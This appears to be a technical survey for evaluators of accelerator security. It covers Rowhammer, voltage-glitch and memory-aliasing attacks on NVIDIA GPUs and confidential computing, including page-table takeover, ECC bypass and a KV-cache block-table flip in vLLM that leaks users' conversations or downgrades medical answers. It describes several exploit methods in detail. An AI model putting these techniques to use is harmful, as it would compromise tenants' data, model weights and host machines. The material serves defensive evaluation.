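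The attack could turn an 8 GB card into one with 80 GB. Unlocking a card took 1 to 48 hours, and one of the ten cards Kate examined had only 64 GB of working memory. She told NVIDIA before publishing, and the company has not commented publicly. The flaw is in the silicon, so NVIDIA can do little for cards already sold.

This permanent fault changed how much memory the chip makes available, but it did not cross a boundary between tenants. Kate had not tested error correction or MIG on the altered cards, and it is unknown whether the same weakness could affect settings that protect tenants. On newer chips, attestation may reveal some such changes. According to an NVIDIA advisory, blowing fuses to switch off faulty memory channels on certain Hopper GPUs alters the measurements that attestation checks.

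The firmware loaded at start-up sets many of the isolation boundaries that apply later. In an earlier voltage attack on an NVIDIA system-on-chip, researchers ran their own code in the secure zone of the boot processor and extracted the first bootloader and key material. They used cheap equipment, and a firmware update could not easily prevent the attack. An evaluator should test start-up separately from normal operation, since a chip that resists glitches under load may still accept altered firmware if glitched at boot.

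### Voltage faults from a neighbour's circuit

Some cloud providers also rent out field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can configure, for neural networks among other uses. Researchers have built FPGA circuits designed solely to draw a lot of current, which makes the supply voltage drop. This can reset the system or, with careful control, cause wrong calculations elsewhere on the same FPGA. Researchers later examined whether such circuits could disturb a processor in the same system.

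On a shared FPGA, a tenant may therefore be able to cause voltage faults without privileged software or physical access. Separating the tenants' memory doesn't prevent this, because the disturbance travels through the power supply. An evaluator should count the FPGA tenant among the attackers who can disturb logic, and ask the provider whether it inspects customers' circuits before loading them.

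GPU tenants cannot configure circuits, but they can change how much current the chip draws by starting and stopping heavy calculations. None of the GPU experiments shows that ordinary code can cause a fault in another partition this way. It is still worth asking the vendor whether partitions share a power supply and how large a voltage drop one partition can cause.

### The missing evidence on accelerator MMUs

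Rowhammer has changed page tables on GPUs, for example in the GeForge attack described in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). None of these voltage, clock and electromagnetic experiments on accelerators is reported to have changed an address translation. That doesn't prove that nobody has done it, and vendors may have unpublished test results.

The table lists the closest results for each weak point in an accelerator's memory protection. A dash means none of these studies reports a relevant result.

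| Weak point | Closest result on an accelerator or other NVIDIA chip | Closest result on another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Page tables in memory | Damage to other data in a Jetson's memory | Damaged page tables on a Raspberry Pi 3 |
| TLB and page-table lookup | – | Wrong translations on a Raspberry Pi 3, cause unknown |
| Access check | – | – |
| Address sent to the memory | Neither shown nor excluded on the Jetsons | Displaced data on a Raspberry Pi 3 |
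| IOMMU settings | – | – |
| Firmware signature check | Researchers' code in the secure zone of an NVIDIA boot processor | Unauthorised code accepted by a phone's TrustZone |
| Firewall and partition registers | Altered fuses on the GA100, but none known to separate tenants | – |

The gap is not evidence that accelerators' MMUs resist faults. Horvath and colleagues targeted the memory interface, and Qiu and colleagues targeted calculations. Both judged their faults mainly by wrong data and wrong model outputs. A brief address-translation error would also have produced wrong outputs or a crash, and neither experiment was designed to distinguish such an error from other faults.

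The Jetson results allow an estimate of how such a fault would affect an encrypted page table. The fault would randomize both of the 8-byte page table entries in a 16-byte block. Suppose the 48 GB card with the older NVIDIA entry format encrypted its memory in the same way. An ordinary program could reach GPU memory through a random entry only if the valid bit were 1 (a chance of 1/2), the aperture field selected GPU memory (1/4), the privileged bit were 0 (1/2) and the frame number existed on the card (3/8). The combined chance is 3/128, or about 2 percent, and the possibility of an unsupported data layout would lower it further.

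Without encryption, about 93 percent of single-bit flips in the 25-bit frame number lead to existing memory. Excluding the top bit, which this card doesn't need, raises that to 97 percent. Encryption would therefore turn most page-table faults into refused accesses. But some pulses over the memory packages damaged thousands of blocks at once, and if many of those blocks held page tables, a few of the wrong entries would probably be usable.

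Simulation cannot yet replace hardware tests of the MMU. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used software to flip bits in the registers of programs running on an A100. This can corrupt an address before it reaches the MMU, but it cannot reproduce a wrong TLB entry or a failed access check. Simulators that model a GPU's internal circuits could in principle reproduce these faults, but Chai and colleagues note that current GPU designs are usually secret, which limits such simulators to old GPUs.

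A direct experiment would write a unique label into every page of memory, apply faults while the GPU reads the pages, and check which labels come back. Encryption would make the result easier to interpret on a Jetson, because random bytes would point to damaged data or a fault on the memory wires, while an intact label from another page would mean the address was wrong before it reached the encryption hardware.

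## Bit flips in accelerator memory that rewrite page tables

Rowhammer is the only kind of fault that researchers have reported using to change an address translation on an accelerator. A program causes it, but the disturbance in the memory cells is physical. On an NVIDIA GPU, some of those cells hold the page table entries that keep programs out of each other's memory.

Attacks on page tables began on conventional computers. In 2015 Seaborn and Dullien, of Google's Project Zero, used Rowhammer to gain kernel privileges. Attacks of this kind on CPUs often fill memory with page tables, so that a bit flip in an unpredictable place will probably land in one. The lamp experiment of 2003 filled memory with a different kind of data for the same reason.

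### More flips from the same memory

Ten years later, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6. The attack produced eight flips across four banks, which are blocks of memory rows that a chip operates independently. The flips lowered the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent, but gave the attacker no access to anyone's data.

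Graphics memory had seemed hard to attack because NVIDIA does not publish which addresses share a row, each memory access takes longer on a GPU than on a CPU, and GDDR6 refreshes its rows more often than CPU memory does. The memory chips also contain a defence called target row refresh, which is designed to detect rows that a program activates unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and all the successful GPU attacks bypassed it.

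Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, repeated the GPUHammer attack on their own A6000 and found 11 flips in four banks after more than 30 hours. Their improved method found 379 in the same banks. They then examined 17 cards of this model and produced flips on 16 of them. The rate on those 16 cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, even though all had Samsung memory. An evaluator who tests one card therefore learns little about how many flips to expect on another.

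*GPUThor* (2026) compares these attacks with its own, which the researchers tried on four models. All the counts are for memory with error correction (ECC) switched off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB | What the researchers used flips for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Lowering the accuracy of models |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | Changing GPU page tables |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Changing GPU page tables |
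| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Changing GPU page tables |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | Changing GPU page tables |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | Changing GPU page tables |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | Changing GPU page tables, with ECC off and on |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Changing GPU page tables |

The paper's headline figure, up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, compares GPUThor's result on an A5000 with GPUHammer's published result on an A6000. When the researchers ran both methods on the same cards, GPUThor caused between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. Its flip rate on the A5000 is close to the worst published figure for ordinary DDR4 computer memory, about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

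Between 2025 and 2026, researchers learned more about when the A6000's built-in memory defence acts, and the number of bit flips they could cause rose by a factor of several thousand. The memory itself did not get weaker, so a low count in an early test may reflect the limits of the attack more than the strength of the memory.

### How one wrong entry opens all GPU memory

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to physical page 100, and a flip in bit 9 of the frame number changes the entry to point to page 612. The attacker's program can now read and write page 612 through an address it was already allowed to use. If that page holds another customer's data, isolation has failed for one page.

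The damage is far greater if page 612 holds one of the attacker's own page tables. The program can then write to that table as if it were ordinary data. It can enter any frame number, with write permission, to reach the corresponding page, and it can reach every other page in turn by changing the entry again. One flip is enough because the attacker makes all later changes with normal writes. The MMU works correctly throughout, since all the entries are valid.

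GPUBreach used bit flips to rewrite page table entries on an A6000 with ECC off. It found 34 flips in six banks, nine of them at positions in an entry that the attack could use, or about three hours of searching per usable flip. Once a usable flip was found, the attack took 17 seconds on average. Each attempt to redirect an entry to the attacker's own memory had a 44 percent success rate, and the attacker could retry after a failure. GPUThor later cut the whole process on an A6000, including the search, from almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method to about one minute.

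The attack depends on where the driver puts page tables. NVIDIA's driver places the first ones well away from users' data, but once that region is full, it allocates new ones from the same pool as the data. A program's own rows can then be next to rows that hold page tables. Lin and colleagues suggest keeping all page tables in a separate region, a change that could be made with a driver update. An attacker might still disturb the tables indirectly by making the MMU read them very often, though the researchers expect this to be harder on a GPU because its memory responds more slowly. Separating the tables also would not protect model weights, which have to stay in the general pool.

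### What the researchers did with the access

The attack first targeted cryptographic keys. A victim program used NVIDIA's cuPQC library to exchange keys, and each private key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. The attacking program recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges. The software already zeroed the memory after use, but this was not enough to protect the keys.

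Model weights are an easier target because they stay in memory while the service runs. Lin and colleagues copied weights from a running language-model server and report that copying the card's entire memory takes more than ten seconds. The TLB channel that Zhang and colleagues found between MIG partitions would need about five months to leak the same 48 GB. A size limit on leaks that works well against timing channels therefore does not protect the weights once an attacker controls a page table, although the attacker would still have to send them out of the building over the network.

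The researchers also changed the GPU's program code. They replaced one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, and the accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent. The models kept returning valid-looking answers, and their running time changed by less than 7 percent. The researchers had to search for the right instruction among 5,436 candidates, after 1,000 random choices had all failed. None of the weights changed, so a checksum over them would not have detected the attack. Integrity requirements for accelerators therefore need to cover the code in memory too.

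These results apply to programs that take turns on one GPU, and Lin and colleagues say the attack also works with MPS. They list its effect under MIG and in confidential mode as unknown, though the memory-management feature it needs is available in both. No one has tested whether the hardware would block a page table entry that points outside a MIG partition. The memory-management feature is off when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, so GPUBreach in its published form does not work there.

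### From the GPU to the host

A program that can write its own page table entries can also set the aperture field to direct accesses to host memory. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can then read and write all of the host's memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host this way.

With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only the buffers that the driver shares with it. GPUBreach stayed within this limit by using a shared buffer through which the GPU's management processor sends messages to the driver. Each message states its length, and the driver used this number without checking it. GPUBreach changed the number, so the driver copied more data than it had room for and overwrote some of its own records in the kernel's memory. This let the attacking program gain root privileges, meaning full control of the machine.

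The IOMMU worked as designed. It restricts where a device may write but does not check what the device writes there. The driver's designers had assumed that only trusted parts of the GPU could fill these buffers, and Rowhammer made that assumption false. The host-side fix is for the driver to check every value it receives from the GPU.

This weakness does not depend on any particular memory chip. Lin and colleagues confirmed it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card by simulating the flips, since they had seen no real ones on either. The weakness was present in driver versions from 545 to 580. An evaluator can therefore test the driver separately from the memory, even on a card that has never produced a flip. The attack also requires certain kernel addresses, which the researchers assumed the attacker had already learned through another leak.

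Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA on 11 November 2025. The company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

Press reports conflict on the role of the IOMMU. Schneier on Security first reported that the attacks need it off, then added an update about an attack that works with it on. Both are correct, since the first refers to GDDRHammer and GeForge and the second to GPUBreach. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", but GeForge was able to reach the host because the IOMMU was disabled. Many machines disable it by default, so an operator should check that it is on.

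### With error correction switched on

In a July 2025 security notice, NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer. On these workstation cards, ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. It corrects one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detects two, but three flips can look like a single error and cause it to change the wrong bit. Earlier attacks caused so few flips that two or three in the same 16 bytes were very unlikely.

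GPUThor causes enough bit flips that several sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes of memory. With ECC off, the researchers counted 188,584 flips on their four cards. Two flips fell within the same 16 bytes in 387 cases, and three did in two cases, both on the A5000.

The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, which they owned, because the other three cards were rented from a cloud provider that did not let customers change the setting. In four banks of the A6000, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that ECC miscorrected without reporting an error.

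A detected error stops every program on this kind of GPU and forces a reset. The attack caused about one such error per hour. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, the average from a study of data-centre GPUs, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The GPU also replaces the damaged row with a spare after each error, but a memory bank has only eight spares, and one bank of the A6000 ran out within 18 hours. There is strong evidence that this card would fail an availability requirement.

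A double bit flip can give an attacker control of the host even when the GPU detects it, because code that is already running can keep using the corrupted data for up to about 10 milliseconds. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to gain root privileges on the host, but only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in locations suitable for this attack.

The triple flip caused a silent error, so the GPU kept running normally and the researchers could use the slower method from GPUBreach to gain root privileges on the host with the IOMMU enabled.

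| Attack | ECC on the GPU | IOMMU | Result on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | Off | Off | Access to all host memory |
| GeForge | Off | Off | Access to all host memory |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Root privileges |
| GPUThor, detected double flip | On | Off | Root privileges |
| GPUThor, silent triple flip | On | On | Root privileges |

The last row is based on one triple flip on one card. The A6000 has 384 banks, so the four tested banks are about 1 percent of its memory. One vulnerable location in four banks suggests roughly 100 on the whole card, but with only one observation the true number could plausibly be between 2 and 500. A separate campaign on four banks of the same card, with ECC off, found no triple flips. An evaluator who tested only a few banks could easily conclude that ECC had held.

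*GPUThor* calls ECC "easily bypassed", which overstates its results. The attack on the A6000 took about one minute with ECC off, but four days of preparation and then less than two minutes with ECC on. The experiments with ECC on also assumed a machine with one user, so they show an ordinary program taking over its host but do not include an attack on a second customer. Four days is still a short time for someone who rents a card by the month, so an operator who relies on ECC alone delays the attack but does not prevent it.

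The 10-millisecond delay also exposes a flaw in the sample requirement for a shared card. Under that requirement, an error counted as a pass if the GPU reported it. On the A6000, an attack could cause a reported error and still take control of the host. A better requirement would also forbid any program from using the damaged value before the GPU stops. The evaluator would then have to measure how long code keeps running on each card after an error is detected.

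ECC does make an attack easier to notice, because an administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors or replaced rows. According to *GPUThor*, the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then mostly stops rising, so a steady reading doesn't prove that the attack has ended. Silent errors never trigger a row replacement. An attacker without special privileges can also read this counter to check whether the hammering is working.

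The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August 2026, when the company planned to publish a security notice.

### Cards that did not flip

Several cards resisted these attacks. The table combines the published results, all of them from NVIDIA GPUs.

| Card | Result |
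|---|---|
| RTX A6000 (Ampere generation) | Flips on 16 of 17 cards in GDDRHammer |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 | Flips in GPUThor |
| RTX 3060, a gaming card | 1,171 flips in GeForge, according to Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 6000 Ada | No flips on eight cards in GDDRHammer |
| Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, other Ada workstation cards | No flips in GPUThor |
| A30, a data-centre card with HBM2 | No flips in GPUThor |

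The GPU design does not explain the difference. The A10 uses the same GA102 design as the vulnerable A5000 and A6000, and the laptop RTX 3080 uses the same GA104 design as the A4000. *GPUThor* suggests that the memory chips contain different versions of target row refresh. Some may also use refresh management, a newer feature that gives a memory chip extra time for refreshes when a program activates its rows very often.

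"No flips" means that a particular attack failed on the particular cards tested. If the eight Ada cards were a random sample, up to 31 percent of such cards could still be vulnerable to the same attack, at the 95 percent confidence level. GPUThor's tests of the resistant cards covered only 1 GB of memory on each. The attack was also designed around how memory behaves on the A4000 to A6000 cards, so a chip whose defence runs on a different schedule might resist this version but be vulnerable to one designed for that schedule.

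ECC had never been able to handle three bit flips in the same 16 bytes, but nobody had managed to cause them before GPUThor. Until then, no published attack had defeated ECC on a GPU, which was a fair reason to recommend it.

A claim of immunity would need a reason why the memory's bits cannot flip. For example, a memory chip could count the activations of every row and refresh the neighbouring rows before the count is high enough to cause a flip, but its designer would have to know that threshold. Published tests of much older DDR3 memory found a threshold of about 139,000 activations. On an A6000, Hu and colleagues measured about 13,000 with one method but only 8,500 with a better one. A later method may need even fewer, so a defence should leave a wide margin below any measured threshold.

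### HBM and LPDDR

There is little evidence about the accelerators that hold the most valuable models. These usually have HBM, and none of the attacks above has flipped a bit in HBM on a GPU. But the A30 is the only HBM card in GPUThor's list, and its HBM2 is older than the memory in current data-centre accelerators.

There are still reasons to take the risk seriously. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues published an experimental study of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips in 2023, and *GPUThor* cites it for a built-in defence similar to the one in GDDR6. Manufacturers would have little reason to include this defence if they thought the cells could not be disturbed. Lin and colleagues read NVIDIA's 2025 notice as saying that GPUs of the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected, and Hopper's data-centre GPUs use HBM.

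Newer memory types such as HBM3 and GDDR7 support error correction inside the memory chip, in addition to any ECC in the GPU. This makes single flips harmless but also hides them, so an evaluator may see no errors in memory where many cells are flipping one at a time. Researchers have already overcome this kind of correction in DDR5 memory on conventional computers. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine an error to the program it affects, but only if they detect it. This should reduce the crashes that GPUThor caused for other users.

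No Rowhammer attack has been shown on an HBM accelerator, but very few attempts have been published. The vendor could supply better evidence by testing the memory with its internal error correction switched off, which an outside tester usually cannot do.

Bit flips were demonstrated earlier in LPDDR, the memory used in robots and other edge devices. In 2018 Frigo, Giuffrida and colleagues used a phone's built-in graphics processor to flip bits in its LPDDR3, and later work has done the same in LPDDR4. Hu and colleagues cite a threshold of 4,800 activations for LPDDR4, which is lower than the one they report for GDDR6. Memory encryption, as on the Jetsons, would make it hard for an attacker to control the effect of such a flip.

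### A page table in the serving software

An attacker can also get past the boundary between customers without altering the GPU's page tables. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) attacks a similar table inside the software that runs language models.

A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, for each token the model has read, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. vLLM, a widely used serving program, divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. Each customer's request has a block table that lists the numbers of the blocks holding its keys and values, so a request of 32 tokens would have two entries.

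The block table does the same job as a page table, but the hardware does not check it. One serving program handles all the requests, so the MMU lets it read every block. If one number in the table changes, the model reads part of a different conversation and continues from there. This violates no access rights and leaves the weights and cached text intact. Dividing the GPU with MIG would not help, because the customers share one program inside one partition.

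Each block number is a 32-bit integer. In a cache of 16,384 blocks, a flip in any of the 14 lowest bits gives the number of another existing block. A flip in any of the other 18 gives a number outside the cache, which a simple range check would catch. Whether an existing block holds another customer's text depends on how full the cache is. Wang and colleagues found conditions under which the attacker can predict the target. In other cases, the request may pick up text from any conversation in the cache.

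If a bit flip changes the attacker's entry, the model reads the victim's conversation and may reveal it in its answer to the attacker. The researchers demonstrated such leaks with seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. If the flip changes the victim's entry instead, text that the attacker prepared influences the answer the victim receives.

To measure the second effect, Wang and colleagues built 248 medical scenarios from patients' messages. They compared the model's normal answer with its answer after the fault, using five other language models as judges. They counted a "covert downgrade" when the altered answer recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the patient's question, which would make the error hard for a patient to notice. The rate ranged from 5.2 to 41.1 percent across the seven models and five judges.

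These percentages measure what happens after an entry has changed, not how often an attacker could change one, and they rely on the judgement of language models rather than doctors. As a proof of concept, the researchers carried out both kinds of attack on vLLM with real Rowhammer flips. They simulated the faults in software for two other serving programs, SGLang and Sonar.

One version of vLLM's model-running code keeps the block table in host memory and copies the relevant rows to the GPU before each pass through the model. A newer version keeps the table in GPU memory when the model runs on a GPU. A bit flip in host memory could therefore mix up two customers' conversations even if no bits flip in the accelerator's memory. An evaluator has to find out where the table is stored and test that memory with the ECC setting the operator uses.

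Wang and colleagues reported the vulnerability to the developers of vLLM and SGLang in September 2026, and to those of Sonar later that month. vLLM's developers confirmed it within a week, and Sonar's maintainer reproduced it on 10 November. Both projects proposed patches that check whether a block is assigned to the request using it. This catches a block number that is within range but assigned to another request. The researchers tested the patches and found them effective, though the check adds time whenever the model produces an answer.

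The protection also depends on when the software checks the table. If it checks the table in host memory and then copies it to the GPU, a bit flip in the copy could still redirect a request. An evaluator should test whether the patched software rejects an entry changed before the copy and one changed after it.

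## Memory encryption and attestation under physical attack

A patch to vLLM can keep one customer's conversation from reaching another, but the machine's operator can replace vLLM. Customers who distrust the operator can rent an accelerator with confidential computing, the strongest protection now sold for model weights on someone else's machine. This protection depends on the host's processor as much as on the GPU, and the physical attacks that have defeated it so far went through the host.

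### What a confidential GPU encrypts

The GPU serves a confidential virtual machine on the host. The host's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and shields it from the operator's software, using TDX on Intel processors and SEV-SNP on AMD processors. The virtual machine receives the weights first, and its driver then sends them to the GPU.

On their way to the GPU, model weights pass through a buffer that the operator's software can read and over wires that the operator can tap. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the sender encrypts each message with AES-GCM, adds a tag that depends on the contents, and includes a counter in the encryption so that identical messages look different. The receiver keeps its own count and rejects any altered or repeated message. A bit flip on this link therefore causes an error instead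 of a wrong weight.

On an H100, the weights are encrypted only until they reach the protected region of HBM. They are unencrypted there and in the caches and registers. A firewall keeps the host out of this region, and NVIDIA engineers describe a second one in ACM Queue that blocks other GPUs connected by NVLink.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the package to probe the HBM, because the dense wiring makes this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This is a good reason not to worry much about eavesdropping inside the package, but a weaker reason to dismiss faults, since a voltage glitch or heat might change a value in HBM without anyone opening the package.

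| Product and mode | Host link | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used | Plain, inside the package |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Plain | Plain, inside the package |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | Unclear |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted | Not used | Encrypted, outside the package |

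The table draws on the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, release notes from NVIDIA (2025), and a later NVIDIA post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for speed, so an operator who could tap those links would see whatever the GPUs exchange.

It is uncertain whether Blackwell's data-centre GPUs encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 does. NVIDIA's white paper describes encryption of the links and refers only in passing to keys for "GPU memories", while the release notes mention encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000. A buyer who needs encrypted HBM should get written confirmation for the exact product.

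Confidential mode reduces speed only slightly. In NVIDIA's tests of the large language model Qwen 3.5 on B300 GPUs, it lowered throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. For the next generation, NVIDIA promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to protect a whole Vera Rubin rack.

Other makers have fewer products of this kind on sale. *Confidential LLM Inference* found in 2025 that NVIDIA had the only such accelerator entering the market on a large scale. AMD and Intel have specified how their server processors can admit a trusted device to a confidential virtual machine, but the device needs matching hardware, so a buyer of an AMD accelerator has to check whether that model has it. Google announced in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on TPUs in a protected environment, but this is a service for Google's own models. Researchers have also built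 designs for Graphcore's processors and for neural processing units.

### What stays visible to the operator

Gu and colleagues tested an H100 in confidential mode for data that still crossed to the host unprotected. The driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor through a queue in shared memory. It encrypts the contents of each command but not the queue's headers, which include the pointers to the next command to read or write. An operator could change these pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, even without being able to read or forge them.

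The researchers counted the blocked control registers in a 16 MB window that the host can access. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and asked why the host needs these registers.

The memory wipe between customers deserves particular attention in a fault evaluation. If the GPU encrypted its HBM, deleting the key would make the previous customer's weights unreadable. The H100 stores the weights unencrypted, so their secrecy depends on the wipe happening. The driver signs its wipe commands, which stops the operator from changing them. The signal that reports completion is unsigned, so an operator could tamper with it. Nobody has shown that a customer can recover old weights this way. An evaluator could fill the protected region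 with known values, disturb the GPU during the wipe, and check whether any of the values remain.

### What attestation proves

Before sending a model's decryption key, a customer wants evidence that the machine is what the operator claims. NVIDIA fuses a secret signing key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the chip combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs an attestation report that can hold up to 64 measurements. The customer's software verifies the certificate chain up to NVIDIA, checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with published reference values.

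The host's processor produces its own report on the virtual machine. NVIDIA's attestation service can check both reports together, and the customer then releases the key into the virtual machine.

Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, and covers firmware and configuration. It doesn't cover page tables, which change constantly, or the contents of a TLB. If a later fault misdirects a memory access, the attestation report therefore remains valid. Repeating the attestation might reveal a changed setting if that setting is measured, so an evaluator should ask NVIDIA for a list of the measured settings.

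### Where the encryption engine sits, and whose key it uses

Memory encryption can also limit the damage from a wrong address translation, but only in some designs. The encryption engine usually sits below the MMU, as it does on the Jetsons, and cannot detect a wrong translation.

Suppose two customers share an accelerator whose encryption engine uses one key, K, for all of memory. The engine stores data P at address A as E(K, A, P). A fault then changes one of the first customer's page table entries to point to A, where the second customer keeps a weight. The engine decrypts with K and A, the same values it used to encrypt, so the first customer reads the weight.

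If each customer has a separate key, the engine decrypts the second customer's data with the first customer's key and returns random bytes. The table compares the two designs for encryption without an integrity check.

| Fault | One key for everyone | One key per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Read through a wrong page table entry | Returns the other customer's data | Returns random bytes |
| Write through a wrong page table entry | Replaces the other customer's data with a chosen value | Replaces it with what will decrypt to random bytes |
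| Read from a wrong address, changed on the wires | Returns random bytes | Returns random bytes |
| Old encrypted data put back at its original address | Returns the old data | Returns the old data, if the key is the same |

Separate keys protect secrecy against a wrong translation, but they don't keep the data intact. They also help only if the engine selects the right key, and a fault can change that selection. In one possible design, the page table entry holds both the frame number and the key number. A single flipped bit would change only one of them, so decryption would produce random bytes. But the pulse on the Raspberry Pi 3 seems to have moved whole entries, and a moved entry would bring the matching key number with it. Taking the key number from a register that belongs to the customer's context is safer, because two separate faults would then have to coincide.

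Host processors already use separate keys for confidential virtual machines. Gu and colleagues describe a design in which an engine in the processor's memory controller applies a temporary key for each one. The H100's HBM has no encryption, so any valid address translation returns unencrypted data. For now this exposes few other virtual machines, because NVIDIA assigns a confidential GPU to one virtual machine at a time and its 2025 release doesn't support sharing through MPS.

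A wrong address translation could still send data out of the GPU, but the H100 has a second barrier. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside that region. A bit flip in the aperture field that redirected a write to the host should therefore cause a memory fault. The copy engines can write outside the region, but they encrypt what they send. Hardware logic enforces both rules, and a glitch might defeat it, but no published experiment has tried this.

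NVIDIA's release notes do not state how many encryption keys the RTX PRO 6000 uses or whether it detects altered data. An evaluator should ask about both before relying on its encryption for more than keeping data secret on the wires.

### Two addresses for one memory cell

All of these designs assume that each physical address maps to its own memory cell. In December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham showed how to break that assumption on a server at a cost of about $10.

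A memory module has a small chip that tells the processor how large the module is. In the attack, called BadRAM, the researchers changed this information so that the module appeared larger than it was. If a 16 GB module reports 32 GB, for example, the processor uses one more address bit than the module has, and the module ignores it. For every address *a* in the lower half,

> cell(*a*) = cell(*a* + 16 GB)

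SEV-SNP records which virtual machine owns each physical page and blocks writes from anyone else. It blocks a write to *a* but may allow one to *a* + 16 GB, even though both addresses reach the same cell. The error occurs in the last step of address mapping, between the memory controller and the cells, after the page tables, the TLB and the access check have worked correctly. ECC that covers only the data does not detect it.

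In a fault evaluation, BadRAM counts as a persistent address fault. An electromagnetic pulse might change an address once in thousands of attempts, while BadRAM's altered memory module misdirects every access to half of its apparent range. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) report in *BadRAM* that this fault broke SEV-SNP's attestation after one brief period of access to the module.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10. According to the notice, an attacker with kernel privileges can also exploit it without physical access if a memory module doesn't properly protect its size information. AMD changed its firmware to check that information at start-up. Intel's TDX and its newer servers with SGX already checked for duplicate addresses at start-up, according to *Rogue Memory*, the BadRAM researchers' website.

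A start-up check shows only that the memory was sound at that moment. In 2025 the Leuven and Birmingham researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven puts its cost at less than 50 euros. The board passes all signals through unchanged while the machine starts, and later redirects protected addresses to memory locations the attacker controls. This attack, Battering RAM, bypassed the fixes for BadRAM on servers with DDR4 memory.

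On Intel's SGX, the attack let the researchers read and write any protected memory, as Intel confirms. This was possible because SGX on these servers encrypts the memory of all protected programs with the same key, so data diverted from one program can decrypt correctly in another. AMD's SEV-SNP uses a separate key for each virtual machine, but the researchers could still corrupt memory or restore old encrypted contents. TDX resists simple aliasing better because it can store a short MAC in the memory's spare ECC bits, which this interposer could not copy along with the data.

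Nobody has published an aliasing attack on an accelerator's own memory. HBM's wires run inside the package, which leaves no room for an interposer. De Meulemeester and Wilke list highly integrated memory and stronger encryption as the two thorough defences against such attacks, although integrated memory limits capacity. An H100's unencrypted HBM may therefore be harder to attack on the bus than its host's encrypted memory.

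GDDR and LPDDR chips are soldered to the board, so an attacker would need to rework those connections. An evaluator can still find aliases with little effort by using the same page labels that would reveal wrong translations, and should run the test both at start-up and during operation.

### Reading keys from encrypted memory

WireTap and TEE.fail, two other attacks from 2025, only observe memory traffic and inject no faults. They still matter for this evaluation because they defeat the attestation that a confidential GPU relies on.

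Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block until the key changes. This is a weakness because an observer can recognise a repeated block without being able to decrypt it. If a program handles only a few possible values, the observer can compile a dictionary of the encrypted blocks that correspond to each one.

While signing, cryptographic code often looks up entries in a table, choosing each one according to a few bits of the secret key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recognised these entries in the memory traffic of a DDR5 server and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's own service rated it as trustworthy.

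Weights are much less exposed to this method. Each encrypted block holds several weights, which have far too many plausible combinations to list in a dictionary. An attacker would first steal a key, then use it to obtain the weights.

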